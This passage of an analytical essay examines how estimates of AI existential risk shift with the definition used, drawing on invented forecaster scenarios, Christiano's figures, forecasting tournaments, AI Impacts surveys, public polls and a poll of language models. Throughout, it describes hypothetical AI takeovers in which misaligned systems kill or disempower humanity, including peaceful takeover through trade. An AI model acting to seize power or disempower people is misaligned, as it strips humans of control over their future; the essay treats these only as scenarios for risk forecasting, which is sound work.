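The table has a question mark because the survey question was about disempowerment "of the human species". The dictator in scenario 7, like the general with obedient AI systems, takes power from most humans but not from the species. The forecaster's total is 19% if the species as a whole must lose power, and 24% if it is enough for most people to lose it.

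A different version of the survey question asked about extinction or disempowerment that results from humans being unable to control future advanced AI systems. Under that wording, only scenarios 1 to 4 would count, for a total of 16%, because the dictator in scenario 7 controls the AI and the people in scenario 5 chose what happened to them. The forecaster's answer would fall even though they still thought a dictatorship was just as likely.

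Definitions based on extinction or collapse exclude the dictatorship, because it leaves plenty of people alive and presumably a large economy. These definitions are meant to avoid moral controversy, yet this may be one of the easiest cases to agree on ethically. Greaves observes that even people who doubt that premature extinction would be very bad are likely to accept that a totalitarian takeover made possible by technology deserves to be called an existential catastrophe.

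### Where the two value rows differ

The total is 12 points higher under the human-values view than under the impartial welfare view. Only 2 of these points come from scenario 4, where conscious AI successors have good lives after killing us. The other 10 come from scenario 6, where nobody is replaced and everyone lives well, but with values we would reject.

The gap in this example therefore comes much less from artificial minds than from value drift among humans. A forecaster who held the human-values view but expected values to change only in ways we would accept on reflection could drop scenario 6 and report 21%, 2 points above the impartial total.

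Of the 31 percentage points in the human-values total, 8 come from scenarios 1, 2 and 4, in which AI kills most or all people. The other 23 come from scenarios in which people lose control to AI, to a dictator or to their own changing values. The forecaster puts the chance of mass death from any cause, including the war in scenario 8, at 11%, so someone who took "a 31% chance of existential catastrophe" to mean mass death would overstate that chance almost threefold.

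### The war that counts only once

The war in Scenario 8 would be the worst event in history so far, but it appears only in the last row, which uses one version of "global catastrophe". ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that this term has no single crisp definition. The definitions in the other rows exclude the war because civilisation recovers.

Under some definitions, scenario 8's score depends on whether civilisation recovers. Greaves's examples of existential catastrophes without extinction include a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a much smaller population at subsistence level, after which advanced civilisation never returns. If scenario 8 ended like that, with world output below $1 trillion a year for a million years, its 3 points would count as unrecoverable collapse, raising that total to 14%, the impartial total to 22% and the human-values total to 34%. Nobody living through the first years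 after the war could tell whether civilisation would recover.

Extinction in scenario 5 does not involve killing, so the probability of extinction can be higher than the probability of 10% of people being killed, even though 10% is a smaller loss. This could easily happen if the forecaster thought that a voluntary change was much more likely than war.

In practice the gap is usually large and in the opposite direction. On *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), Metaculus forecasters gave extinction from any cause a 1% chance. On a related question, they gave a 33% chance that the human population would fall by at least 10% during any five-year period by 2100. The invented forecaster's 9% and 11% are much closer only because the example assigns a 3% chance to a terrible but survivable war. If that 3% became 30%, with the difference taken from the good outcomes, the last row would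 rise to 38% and every other row would stay the same.

### When the definition matters, and when it doesn't

The disempowerment definition and the impartial welfare view both give a total of 19%, but they count different futures. Both include scenarios 1, 2 and 3, which make up 14 points. The disempowerment definition adds the conscious successors and the voluntary change, while the impartial welfare view adds the dictatorship. Two forecasters who each reported 19% might therefore think they agreed, even though only one of them had counted the dictatorship.

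The 11% totals have the same problem. The definitions based on the 5,000 threshold and on collapse count identical scenarios here, but the definition based on mass killing counts the war instead of the voluntary change. A policy that prevented the war would lower the mass-killing total to 8% and leave the other two at 11%.

The spread between the totals also depends on what the forecaster expects. If someone else put the whole 37% on scenario 1, every definition would give 37%, and there would be no point in arguing about the word "doom". Yudkowsky and Soares are close to this position. The definition matters most to people who put a lot of weight on intermediate outcomes, in which humans survive without power or something else of value survives without humans.

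Under the value definitions, some of the 63% of outcomes that the forecaster calls good may also count as disasters. *No easy eutopia* is named for the view that only a narrow range of futures achieve most of what the best ones could. On this view, many other futures fall far short, including some that would look extremely advanced and be full of things we care about. Suppose only 3 of the 63 percentage points belong to that narrow range, and a disaster is any future less than half as good as the best achievable one. The other 60 points then count as disasters, which raises the human-values total from 31% to at least 91%.

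A definition that counts most good-looking futures as disasters isn't much use as a warning. Greaves's formula usually avoids this problem because it measures a loss against the expected value of the future, not the value of the best possible future. But the problem can still arise, because even a small chance of an astronomically better future would greatly raise the expected value.

### If the machines might be conscious

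So far the forecaster has been certain that the machines in scenarios 1 and 3 feel nothing, but few experts would be so sure. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with expertise in areas such as AI, philosophy and forecasting. Their median probability that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle was 90%. They gave a 65% chance that somebody will create such systems by 2100, according to the summary in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). A group of philosophers cited in the same review was less confident. In that group, 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems could be conscious, and 27% rejected it or leaned against it.

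These answers do not tell us whether the particular machines that took over would be conscious. Developers might create digital minds in one laboratory while an unconscious system seized power from another. So let c be the chance that the machines in scenarios 1 and 3 are conscious. Let g be the chance that, if they are, their lives are good enough to keep at least half the value of a good outcome. Two totals change:

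End of intelligent, sentient life = 4% × (1 − c)

Most value lost, impartial welfare view = 7% + 12% × (1 − c × g)

The 7% comes from scenarios 2 and 7, which stay as they were, and the 12% from scenarios 1 and 3. If c is 0.5 and g is 0.6, the first total falls from 4% to 2%, and the second from 19% to

7% + 12% × (1 − 0.3) = 15.4%

If the machines were certain to be conscious and to live well, the totals would be 0% and 7%. Scenario 1 would become another version of scenario 4, in which AI kills everyone and its successors flourish. The range across all eight definitions would then be 0% to 31%.

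The other rows would not change. The figure for literal extinction would still be 9%, because a machine's feelings do not affect whether any *Homo sapiens* are alive. The human-values total would stay at 31% unless the machines also turned out to hold human values.

The machines could also be conscious and miserable. Caviola and Saad's experts were split on whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive overall, so the forecaster can't dismiss this possibility. If c is 1 and g is 0 because the machines suffer, the probability that intelligent, sentient life ends is 0%, its best possible score, even though space is full of minds in pain. The impartial total returns to 19%, the same as when the machines felt nothing. On a scale where a good outcome is worth 100 and an empty universe 0, the suffering might be worth −50 or −5,000, and the total would be 19% either way.

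## How far do the same people's estimates move when the definition changes?

The forecaster with eight scenarios is invented, and few real people publish estimates for more than one definition of disaster. Those who do provide useful evidence because they bring the same beliefs about AI to every question, so any differences between one person's answers come mostly from differences in the questions.

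### Christiano's three numbers

In April 2023 Christiano wrote a blog post because people often asked him how likely a really bad outcome from AI was, and his answer depended on which version of the question they meant. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces his figures:

- AI takes over: 22%
- most humans die within ten years of powerful AI: 20%
- humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI: 46%

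He used "powerful AI" to mean AI good enough to make human labour obsolete. His estimates are now dated, but they are still unusually informative because he explained how they relate to each other.

The 22% for takeover combines a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over and a 7% chance that they don't, but build smarter systems that do. The 20% for deaths combines 11% for deaths through a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, during the upheaval that AI brings. He reached 46% by adding the 22%, the 9% and another 15% for ruining the future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or "driving ourselves crazy".

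In a hundred futures, that gives:

| What happens | Takeover | Most humans die | Future irreversibly damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| AI takes over and most humans live | 11 | – | 11 |
| Most humans die for another reason | – | 9 | 9 |
| The future goes wrong in some other way | – | – | 15 |
| **Total** | **22** | **20** | **46** |

In the remaining 54 futures, none of this happens.

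The first two totals are almost the same, but only 11 futures are in both. Someone who reported that Christiano put the risk at "about 20%" would be right about both takeover and mass death. But a listener could easily conclude that he expected a takeover to kill most people, when he thought that about as likely as not.

None of the three figures is a probability of extinction. Christiano confirmed in the comments that by "most humans" he meant more than half, so a disaster that killed five billion people and spared three billion would count. Extinction would also kill most humans, so it couldn't be more than 20% likely within those ten years. But when he added up the 46%, he relabelled the 9% as "additional extinction probability". After a reader asked about the wording, he said he had been imprecise and had treated most people dying for reasons other than takeover as about as likely as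 everyone dying.

Another reader noticed a smaller problem, which is that deaths counted only if they came within ten years of powerful AI, while the 22% for takeover had no explicit deadline. If AI systems took over and most people died fifteen years after powerful AI arrived, that outcome would be counted in the table's second row. So the chance that a takeover eventually kills most people could be higher than 11 in 22.

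Christiano's estimate for irreversible damage is slightly more than double his estimate for takeover. He also warned that his numbers should be treated as having "0.5 significant figures", and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, which is a twofold range with no change of definition. But on a gloomy day he would presumably raise all three of his estimates together, and irreversible damage must always be at least as likely as takeover, because he counts every takeover as irreversible damage.

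Changing the assumptions moved his estimate further than changing the definition did. In the comments, he guessed that human-built AI systems would have about a 50% chance of taking over if nobody tried to avoid a takeover. His estimate without that condition was 15%.

The post cleared up a misunderstanding for at least one reader, who put the chance of irreversible damage at 80–90% and had thought Christiano's figure was nearer 20% than 50%. The reader was surprised to find that the two estimates were closer than that. About 26 points of the gap the reader had imagined came from comparing different events, and the other 34 to 44 points were a real disagreement.

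Christiano has not published a new set of figures organized the same way, but his one-year estimates from November 2026 allow a rough comparison. He put the chance that misaligned AI ends a person's normal life at 20%, Wilkins reported, which is again about twice the 10% chance of takeover he gave Patel.

He has given no new number for most people dying, although the subtitle of the article by Wells reads as if he had. It reports him as having said that AI "will probably kill most of us". The coin flip in his lecture was about takeover within three years. If about half of takeovers kill most people, as he thought in 2023, the chance that most people die this way is

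0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

which is a terrible risk, but well short of "probably", and it applies only to all-out development.

### Catastrophe and extinction in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested two definitions on the same people on a much larger scale. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants: 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on various risks. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, wrote out their reasons, and revised their numbers over four stages. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations. Forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 could not be checked in time to reward accuracy, so for distant questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say.

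One pair of questions was about AI. A "catastrophe" meant that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant that AI would reduce the population below 5,000. The median forecasts for 2100 were:

| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Catastrophe ÷ extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 4.0 |
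| **Experts ÷ superforecasters** | **5.6** | **7.9** | |

Estimates differed by a factor of four to six between definitions and by a factor of six to eight between groups, so the choice of definition mattered almost as much as the choice of whom to ask. A journalist who compared the experts' 3% for extinction with the superforecasters' 2% for catastrophe would wrongly conclude that the two groups nearly agreed.

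Participants who thought extinction unlikely argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, since millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would gain little from the effort of hunting them down. This is a reason to doubt that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, but it doesn't make a disaster that kills 800 million people in cities any less likely. The argument also holds only if the AI would have to go looking for people, and the industrial growth that Greenblatt and Soares describe would kill them wherever they lived.

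The gap between the definitions was far wider over a short period. For 2030, the superforecasters gave catastrophe 0.01% and extinction 0.0001%, a hundredfold difference. Few people have practice distinguishing one chance in ten thousand from one in a million, so the exact ratio is not very reliable. But a wider gap over a short period makes sense, because a moderately capable AI system might help to kill a great many people, while killing nearly everyone would probably take a much more powerful one, which those forecasters did not expect by 2030.

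The definition also changed which danger the superforecasters ranked higher. They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. They evidently thought a nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people but leave many survivors, and that an AI disaster, if one happened, was much more likely to kill everyone.

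Other changes to the question had effects of similar size. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that somebody would develop AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2070, their median for extinction rose from 0.225% to 1%. The same group's median in the main tournament was 0.38%, not 0.225%, so apparently asking again was enough to move the figure by a factor of 1.7. Phrasing changed the public's estimates by more than any definition in this debate does. Their median estimate of the risk fell by a factor of 750,000, from 5% to 1 in 15 million, either because the organisers had offered different example probabilities or because they had asked for odds instead of percentages.

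Most of the tournament's weaknesses affect the comparison between groups more than the comparison between definitions. About 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, against 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts may have been unusually worried to begin with. Participants also complained about colleagues who made little effort. One recalled people who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is inconsistent because a later deadline can't make an event less likely.

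The probability estimates themselves are also out of date. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but OpenAI seems to have spent about $60 million on GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. One participant who had put extinction from AI at 22% during the tournament later guessed that it was somewhere in the 30s. There is less reason to think that the ratio between the estimates for catastrophe and extinction has changed, but nobody has rerun the tournament to check.

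### Sceptics and worriers

The Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with a study of people who disagreed sharply about AI. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement.

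For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe (extinction or unrecoverable collapse) by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The debate caused little of even this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after GPT-4.

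The concerned group's final figure was about 170 times the sceptics'. To see whether this gap depended on the definition, the researchers also asked for the probability that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. If this question, like the main one, was about deaths caused by AI, this is the cleanest comparison in the study, because the deadline stayed the same.

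Under the new definition, the sceptics' estimate rose by a factor of about eight and the concerned group's by a factor of only 1.6. The sceptics seem to have thought that a disaster that killed most people would usually stop short of ending civilisation, while the concerned participants thought it would usually end it. The new definition doesn't cover every case the old one did, since an economy could collapse for a million years without 60% of people dying in any five-year period, but few participants can have had that case in mind.

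When the definition changed, the ratio between the two groups' estimates fell from about 170 to 32, but the difference grew from 20 to 31 percentage points. The ratio might be more useful for judging whether the groups share a similar outlook, but estimating how many deaths to expect requires the difference.

### The thousand-year question

A third question produced something that looks like agreement. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to bring about at least one of several bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The outcomes were:

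- human extinction, whether an AI system caused it on purpose, caused it by accident, or was a tool that people misused;
- a fall of at least half in the human population because of misaligned AI;
- a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale because of misaligned AI, accidents or misuse.

The median sceptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40%.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.12% to 30% when the researchers both widened the set of outcomes and extended the deadline from 2100 to about 3023. We can't tell from the medians how much of the rise came from either change, so we can't conclude that a broader definition alone brings the two sides into agreement.

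A rough calculation gives an idea of the possibilities. Suppose the sceptics thought that the risk of these wider outcomes was the same every year. A 30% chance over a thousand years would then mean the following chance over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100:

1 − 0.7^(77/1000) ≈ 2.7%

On that assumption, the wider definition multiplied the sceptics' figure by about 23, from 0.12% to 2.7%, and the longer period multiplied it by another 11. If they instead expected almost all of the danger to come after 2100, and would have put the wider outcomes at only 0.3% by then, the definition multiplied their figure by 2.5 and the longer period multiplied it by another 100.

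The second version may be closer to what they believed. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics spread their probability fairly evenly over the thousand years, while the concerned group concentrated it before 2100. But the sceptics' answer to another question suggests that they expected the most dangerous period to begin late. The researchers asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

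The 405-year gap cannot come from different ideas about doom, because everyone answered the same question and it did not mention doom. Both groups also had similar expectations of AI's cognitive abilities, putting the chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 at around 90%. They disagreed about what would follow. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities before it could do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

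The displacement question is a poor measure of how bad the participants thought the future would be. People who freely chose to follow the advice of wise AI systems might count as displaced, and it is unclear how to classify people who merged with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that its definition of AI takeover might not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad, and that a better definition might make the forecasts more useful.

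### The quarter that the definition caught

In the discussion after the study's publication, Ryan Greenblatt raised a more basic problem, writing that extinction and unrecoverable collapse covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. By default, he expected the economy to expand massively and whoever was in power to keep some humans around. Such a world would not meet the output or population condition, even if humanity had lost nearly everything it might have had.

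In one of his examples, AI systems kill hundreds of millions or billions of people while taking over, then leave the survivors perhaps a billionth of all resources, still enough to support an enormous population of digital people. In another, AI systems kill nearly everyone but cryopreserve fewer than a million people so that they have the option of bringing humanity back, which they eventually do. In the most peaceful example, AI systems obtain legal rights, compete in the economy, respect ordinary property, and end up owning almost everything without killing anyone.

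In 2024, Greenblatt counted the peaceful case as an existential catastrophe because of the loss of long-run potential, though he accepted that people might disagree about how bad it is, since everyone alive could live out a full and comfortable life. The AI systems in this scenario would gain their power mostly through trade, so it would probably not count as a takeover under the definition he adopted in his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, and would add nothing to an estimate based on that definition.

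The researchers replied that the concerned group gave a 32% chance to the death of more than 60% of humanity, so the definition seemed to have captured much of what worried them. Greenblatt agreed that the group apparently saw things differently from him. The researchers welcomed his examples and said the definition should be about control over resources and power. He had proposed testing for that by asking whether the AI systems in charge could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. The systems must also be ones that nobody intended as successors, or that turned out badly misaligned.

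None of this evidence supports multiplying the concerned group's 20% by four to correct for the missing catastrophes, which would give 80%. The factor of four depends on Greenblatt's picture of a takeover, in which many people usually survive. For someone who expects a takeover to kill everyone, the correct factor is close to one. The definition may therefore exclude very little of what the respondents fear, even if it excludes most of what a critic fears.

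### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, wrote in 2026 that he saw about a 35% chance of AI takeover within ten years, and that he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would happen to people afterwards. With Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover, this implies

35% × 25% ≈ 9%

for takeover followed by extinction. Shlegeris's number therefore falls by a factor of four if doom means that everyone dies, although some of those extinctions could come long after the ten years.

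Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gives estimates that hardly change with the definition. On the podcast Doom Debates he put p(doom) at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at no less than 9%, so at least three-quarters of the doom he expects is extinction within a few decades. A commenter under Christiano's 2023 post found that share implausibly high, and gave figures of 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050. The commenter's p(doom) is five times Buterin's, although their estimates of extinction by 2050 are almost the same. Some of the gap between the commenter's two figures is again due to dates, because doom as the commenter uses the term can come after 2050.

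Changing which causes count can move an estimate as much as changing which outcomes count. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone, and guessed about 8% for extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI. The first figure covers only about a quarter of the combined risk.

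The widest set of recent estimates from one person is in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026). Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, defines a point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems to pass that point will want to. This is the figure he calls his p(doom). If they don't eliminate us, he sees a further 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, or a nuclear war or lethal pandemic on the way to superintelligence. His total for a disaster of either kind is therefore

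20% + (80% × 30%) = 44%

He does not add the two figures, and people who quote his p(doom) will normally quote the 20%. The 20% is also not quite a probability of extinction, because a bioweapon that killed everyone would count toward the other 24 points.

As with Christiano, the wider definition roughly doubles Alexander's estimate, and a change of assumptions moves it at least as much. He would raise the 20% to 50% if companies pursued safety only as far as ordinary commercial incentives encouraged.

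On drifting values, he also estimates a 40% chance that the world of 2100 will look like a utopia to the people living in it, and a 20% chance that it will look like one to us as well. The other 20 points include futures in which very effective entertainment keeps people happy while they give up important parts of the human condition.

If success meant a utopia by our own standards, Alexander's probability of failure would be 80%, four times his p(doom). Few people would call all of that doom. A world that reached 2100 with modest progress and no disaster would also count as a failure, and he gives a 25% chance that AI able to do most knowledge work will not arrive until after 2045.

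## Can survey results and headline figures be compared?

In January 2024 many news outlets reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity (Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). The number is probably still the most quoted figure about AI risk. It comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which the research group AI Impacts and academic collaborators surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline, so the 5% isn't a probability of extinction alone.

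The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Someone who answered 5% might have put extinction alone at 5% or at 0.1%. If respondents were consistent, the median for extinction alone could not have been above 5%, but nobody asked them to estimate that risk separately.

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, about 95% of all respondents answered a question of this type. The 1,321 make up only half of the respondents because the organisers randomly gave the rest a different wording. A more serious worry is that only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and those with strong feelings about the future of AI may have been more likely to reply.

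### Why the mean is three times the median

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, went back to the same data and found that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Ten invented respondents show what such a spread does to an average:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80

The ten people's median answer is 5% and their mean is 16.3%, almost exactly as in the survey. The two highest answers contribute 120 of the 163 percentage points in the total. If the highest answer had been 40% instead of 80%, the mean would have fallen to 12.3% and the median would have stayed at 5%.

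The median describes a researcher in the middle of the field, while the mean gives every researcher's opinion equal weight, including those who think disaster is likely. Either can be useful, but IT Brew (2024) reported the median as "an average estimate of 5%" for human extinction. Most readers would take "average" to mean the mean, which was more than three times as high. IT Brew also left out disempowerment.

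### A narrower event with a higher estimate

AI Impacts varied the wording of the question to find out how much it affected the answers. Each respondent saw at most one of the first three versions in this table, and nearly all of them also answered the fourth.

| Event | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
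| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The second event is narrower than the first, because AI advances could also cause a disaster while people remain in control. The second estimate should therefore be no higher than the first, but its median was twice as high.

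Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups' answers. The organisers assigned the wordings at random, so the groups should have held similar beliefs. The gap of 3.2 percentage points between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, which is how much such a gap typically varies between random samples. The previous survey, in 2022, also produced medians of 5% and 10% for these two wordings, though with only about 150 people in each group.

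The doubling of the median exaggerates the effect of the wording. People like round numbers, so answers tend to jump from 5% to 10%. Across the first three wordings, the share of respondents who gave 10% or more ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%. The highest share must be for the wording about control, the only one with a median of 10%. A shift of at most about one respondent in ten was therefore enough to double the median.

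One explanation is that the longer description supplies a mechanism. Psychologists have known since the 1980s that people often judge a detailed story to be more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. Someone who can't quite see how "AI advances" would end humanity may find it easier to imagine once the question mentions losing control. Some respondents may also have read the second question as conditional, asking how likely disaster would be *if* humans couldn't control AI. They could then give a higher number without contradicting themselves.

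On either explanation, many researchers do not seem to have had a settled probability in mind before AI Impacts asked for one. A twofold difference between surveys with different wording is therefore poor evidence that respondents believed different things.

The fourth wording is puzzling too. It was conditional on somebody building high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That condition should raise the estimate, but the mean was only 9%. Respondents had to divide 100% among several kinds of good and bad outcome, which probably made them think harder about the good ones. AI Impacts took the similar medians as a sign that respondents mostly understood "extremely bad" to mean extinction or disempowerment. That may be right, but the means differ almost twofold.

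### Older surveys about lost value

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked people who worked on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would turn out drastically less valuable than it could have been, either because of too little technical safety research or because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Respondents gave higher figures than those in three earlier anonymous surveys with roughly similar questions.

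This doesn't show growing alarm, because the surveys asked about different outcomes. One of the earlier surveys, from a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks, covered only extinction by 2100 through superintelligent AI. Bensinger's survey asked about an outcome that has no deadline and also includes futures in which everyone lives but humanity wastes most of its opportunities. Anyone who thinks that small mistakes in setting up advanced AI could destroy most of the future's value should give that outcome a high probability, even if they expect nobody to die.

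Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett also asked about existential catastrophe that year, but they told researchers to suppose that one had happened because of AI and then estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have caused it. Their percentages therefore don't measure how likely such a catastrophe is. They counted a catastrophe as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This would include a plague that wiped out humanity after it had banned AI, if AI could have stopped the plague.

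### Percentages of people

Polls of the public often produce much larger numbers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. The 53% can't be compared directly with the researchers' 5% because it is a share of people, and we don't know what probability any of them had in mind. "Somewhat likely" could mean 20% to one person and 60% to another.

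In September 2026, about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). This doesn't show that concern had grown since the YouGov survey, because people can see a moderate risk of something they consider unlikely.

Surveys of experts can have the same problem. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and got 111 replies. Despite the title, the survey collected levels of agreement with nine statements, not probabilities. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. The two views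 are compatible, so neither figure can stand in for a p(doom). The statements also gave no time frame and did not define "catastrophic".

How much researchers worry about a risk also differs from how likely they think it is. More than 4,200 AI researchers answered a University College London survey in the summer of 2024, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9% saw more risks. When asked to name their biggest worry, only 3% named existential risk. A researcher who thought AI had a 5% chance of destroying humanity could easily expect net benefits and worry most about disinformation, which is already happening.

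Strong wording can reduce agreement with a survey statement. In a 2022 survey that IFLScience covered, 36% of researchers in natural language processing found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century "on the level of all-out nuclear war". Some who disagreed wrote that they would have accepted a milder phrase, so the survey team thought 36% understated how many were seriously concerned.

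IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security practitioners, gives respondents the most freedom to choose their own scale. It reports that 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. That 61% would include someone with an estimate of 2% and a threshold of 1%, but not someone with an estimate of 20% and a threshold of 30%.

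The latest survey of AI researchers to make news is also hard to compare with the older ones. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of respondents favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted, but supporting a slowdown is different from feeling most optimistic about one. Neither figure is a probability, and people who agree about the risk could disagree about whether slowing down would reduce it.

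### The same words with an added condition

In March 2026, Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares of MIRI surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about Soares's book. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. The survey reused AI Impacts' wording and added one instruction, to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". It set no deadline for the outcome.

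| | Median answer | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| After | 60–80% | 56.9% |

People chose from seven ranges, and the 70% that Kestin and Soares report as the final median is the midpoint of one of them. The median rose by a whole range, although 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The rise of about six points in the mean is a better measure of how much the audience's answers changed. Some of that rise may have been due to politeness towards a speaker who had just argued that AI would kill everyone, although the poll was anonymous.

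The larger gap is between this audience's 50% beforehand and the 5% median among researchers. Kestin and Soares give several likely reasons, including who chooses to attend such a talk, the two years of AI progress between the surveys, and the added condition. Nobody can separate these effects after the fact. The condition alone could be worth a lot, since it more than doubled the estimates of both Christiano and Scott Alexander. Suppose an attendee puts the risk at 50% if development goes unimpeded and at 10% otherwise, and thinks it 40% likely to go unimpeded. Without the condition the answer would be

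(0.4 × 50%) + (0.6 × 10%) = 26%

Even specialists interpret the same wording differently. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median probability of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median includes the answer of one respondent who put extinction itself below 10% and said that disempowerment might not make the future bad. It also includes the answer of another who refused to count disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even with no humans like us around.

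### 241 language models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 large language models from 33 developers the general version of AI Impacts' question, word for word. The question again had no deadline and no added condition. The median answer was 10%, the mean was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers had varied five times as much.

Agreement among the models is weak evidence of a consensus because their answers aren't independent. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which probably include the published polls. About 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers also train models in similar ways to give measured answers to sensitive questions.

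A standard formula shows how much shared influences matter. If the errors of N estimates are equally large and have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging them is only as good as averaging this many independent estimates:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If the errors of 241 models have a correlation of 0.5, the models are equivalent to about 2 independent ones. The true correlation is unknown because nobody knows the right answer to measure errors against, but the narrow range gives no reason to think it is low.

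In Kauk's results, more expensive models gave higher estimates. A typical model costing $0.03 per million tokens (word fragments) of input gave 7%, and one costing $16 gave 13.2%. Expensive models are usually more capable, so they may understand the danger better and not just repeat what they have read, but they may also have been trained on different texts. Newer models gave no higher estimates than older ones, which counts against a simple link with capability. Kauk suggests testing whether the answers stay the same when developers keep published estimates out of the training data.

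### How the event gets lost

Kauk's title refers to "existential risk", while the question was about extinction or disempowerment. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI. A reader who carried the models' 10% over to his essay would mistake it for a 10% chance that everyone dies.

His definition of x-risk affects his estimate of lives saved. He writes that cutting the probability of x-risk by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation, or 0.1% of everyone alive. That is correct if x-risk means extinction. If it also included takeovers, and half of the catastrophes killed everyone and the rest killed no one, the same cut would save about four million.

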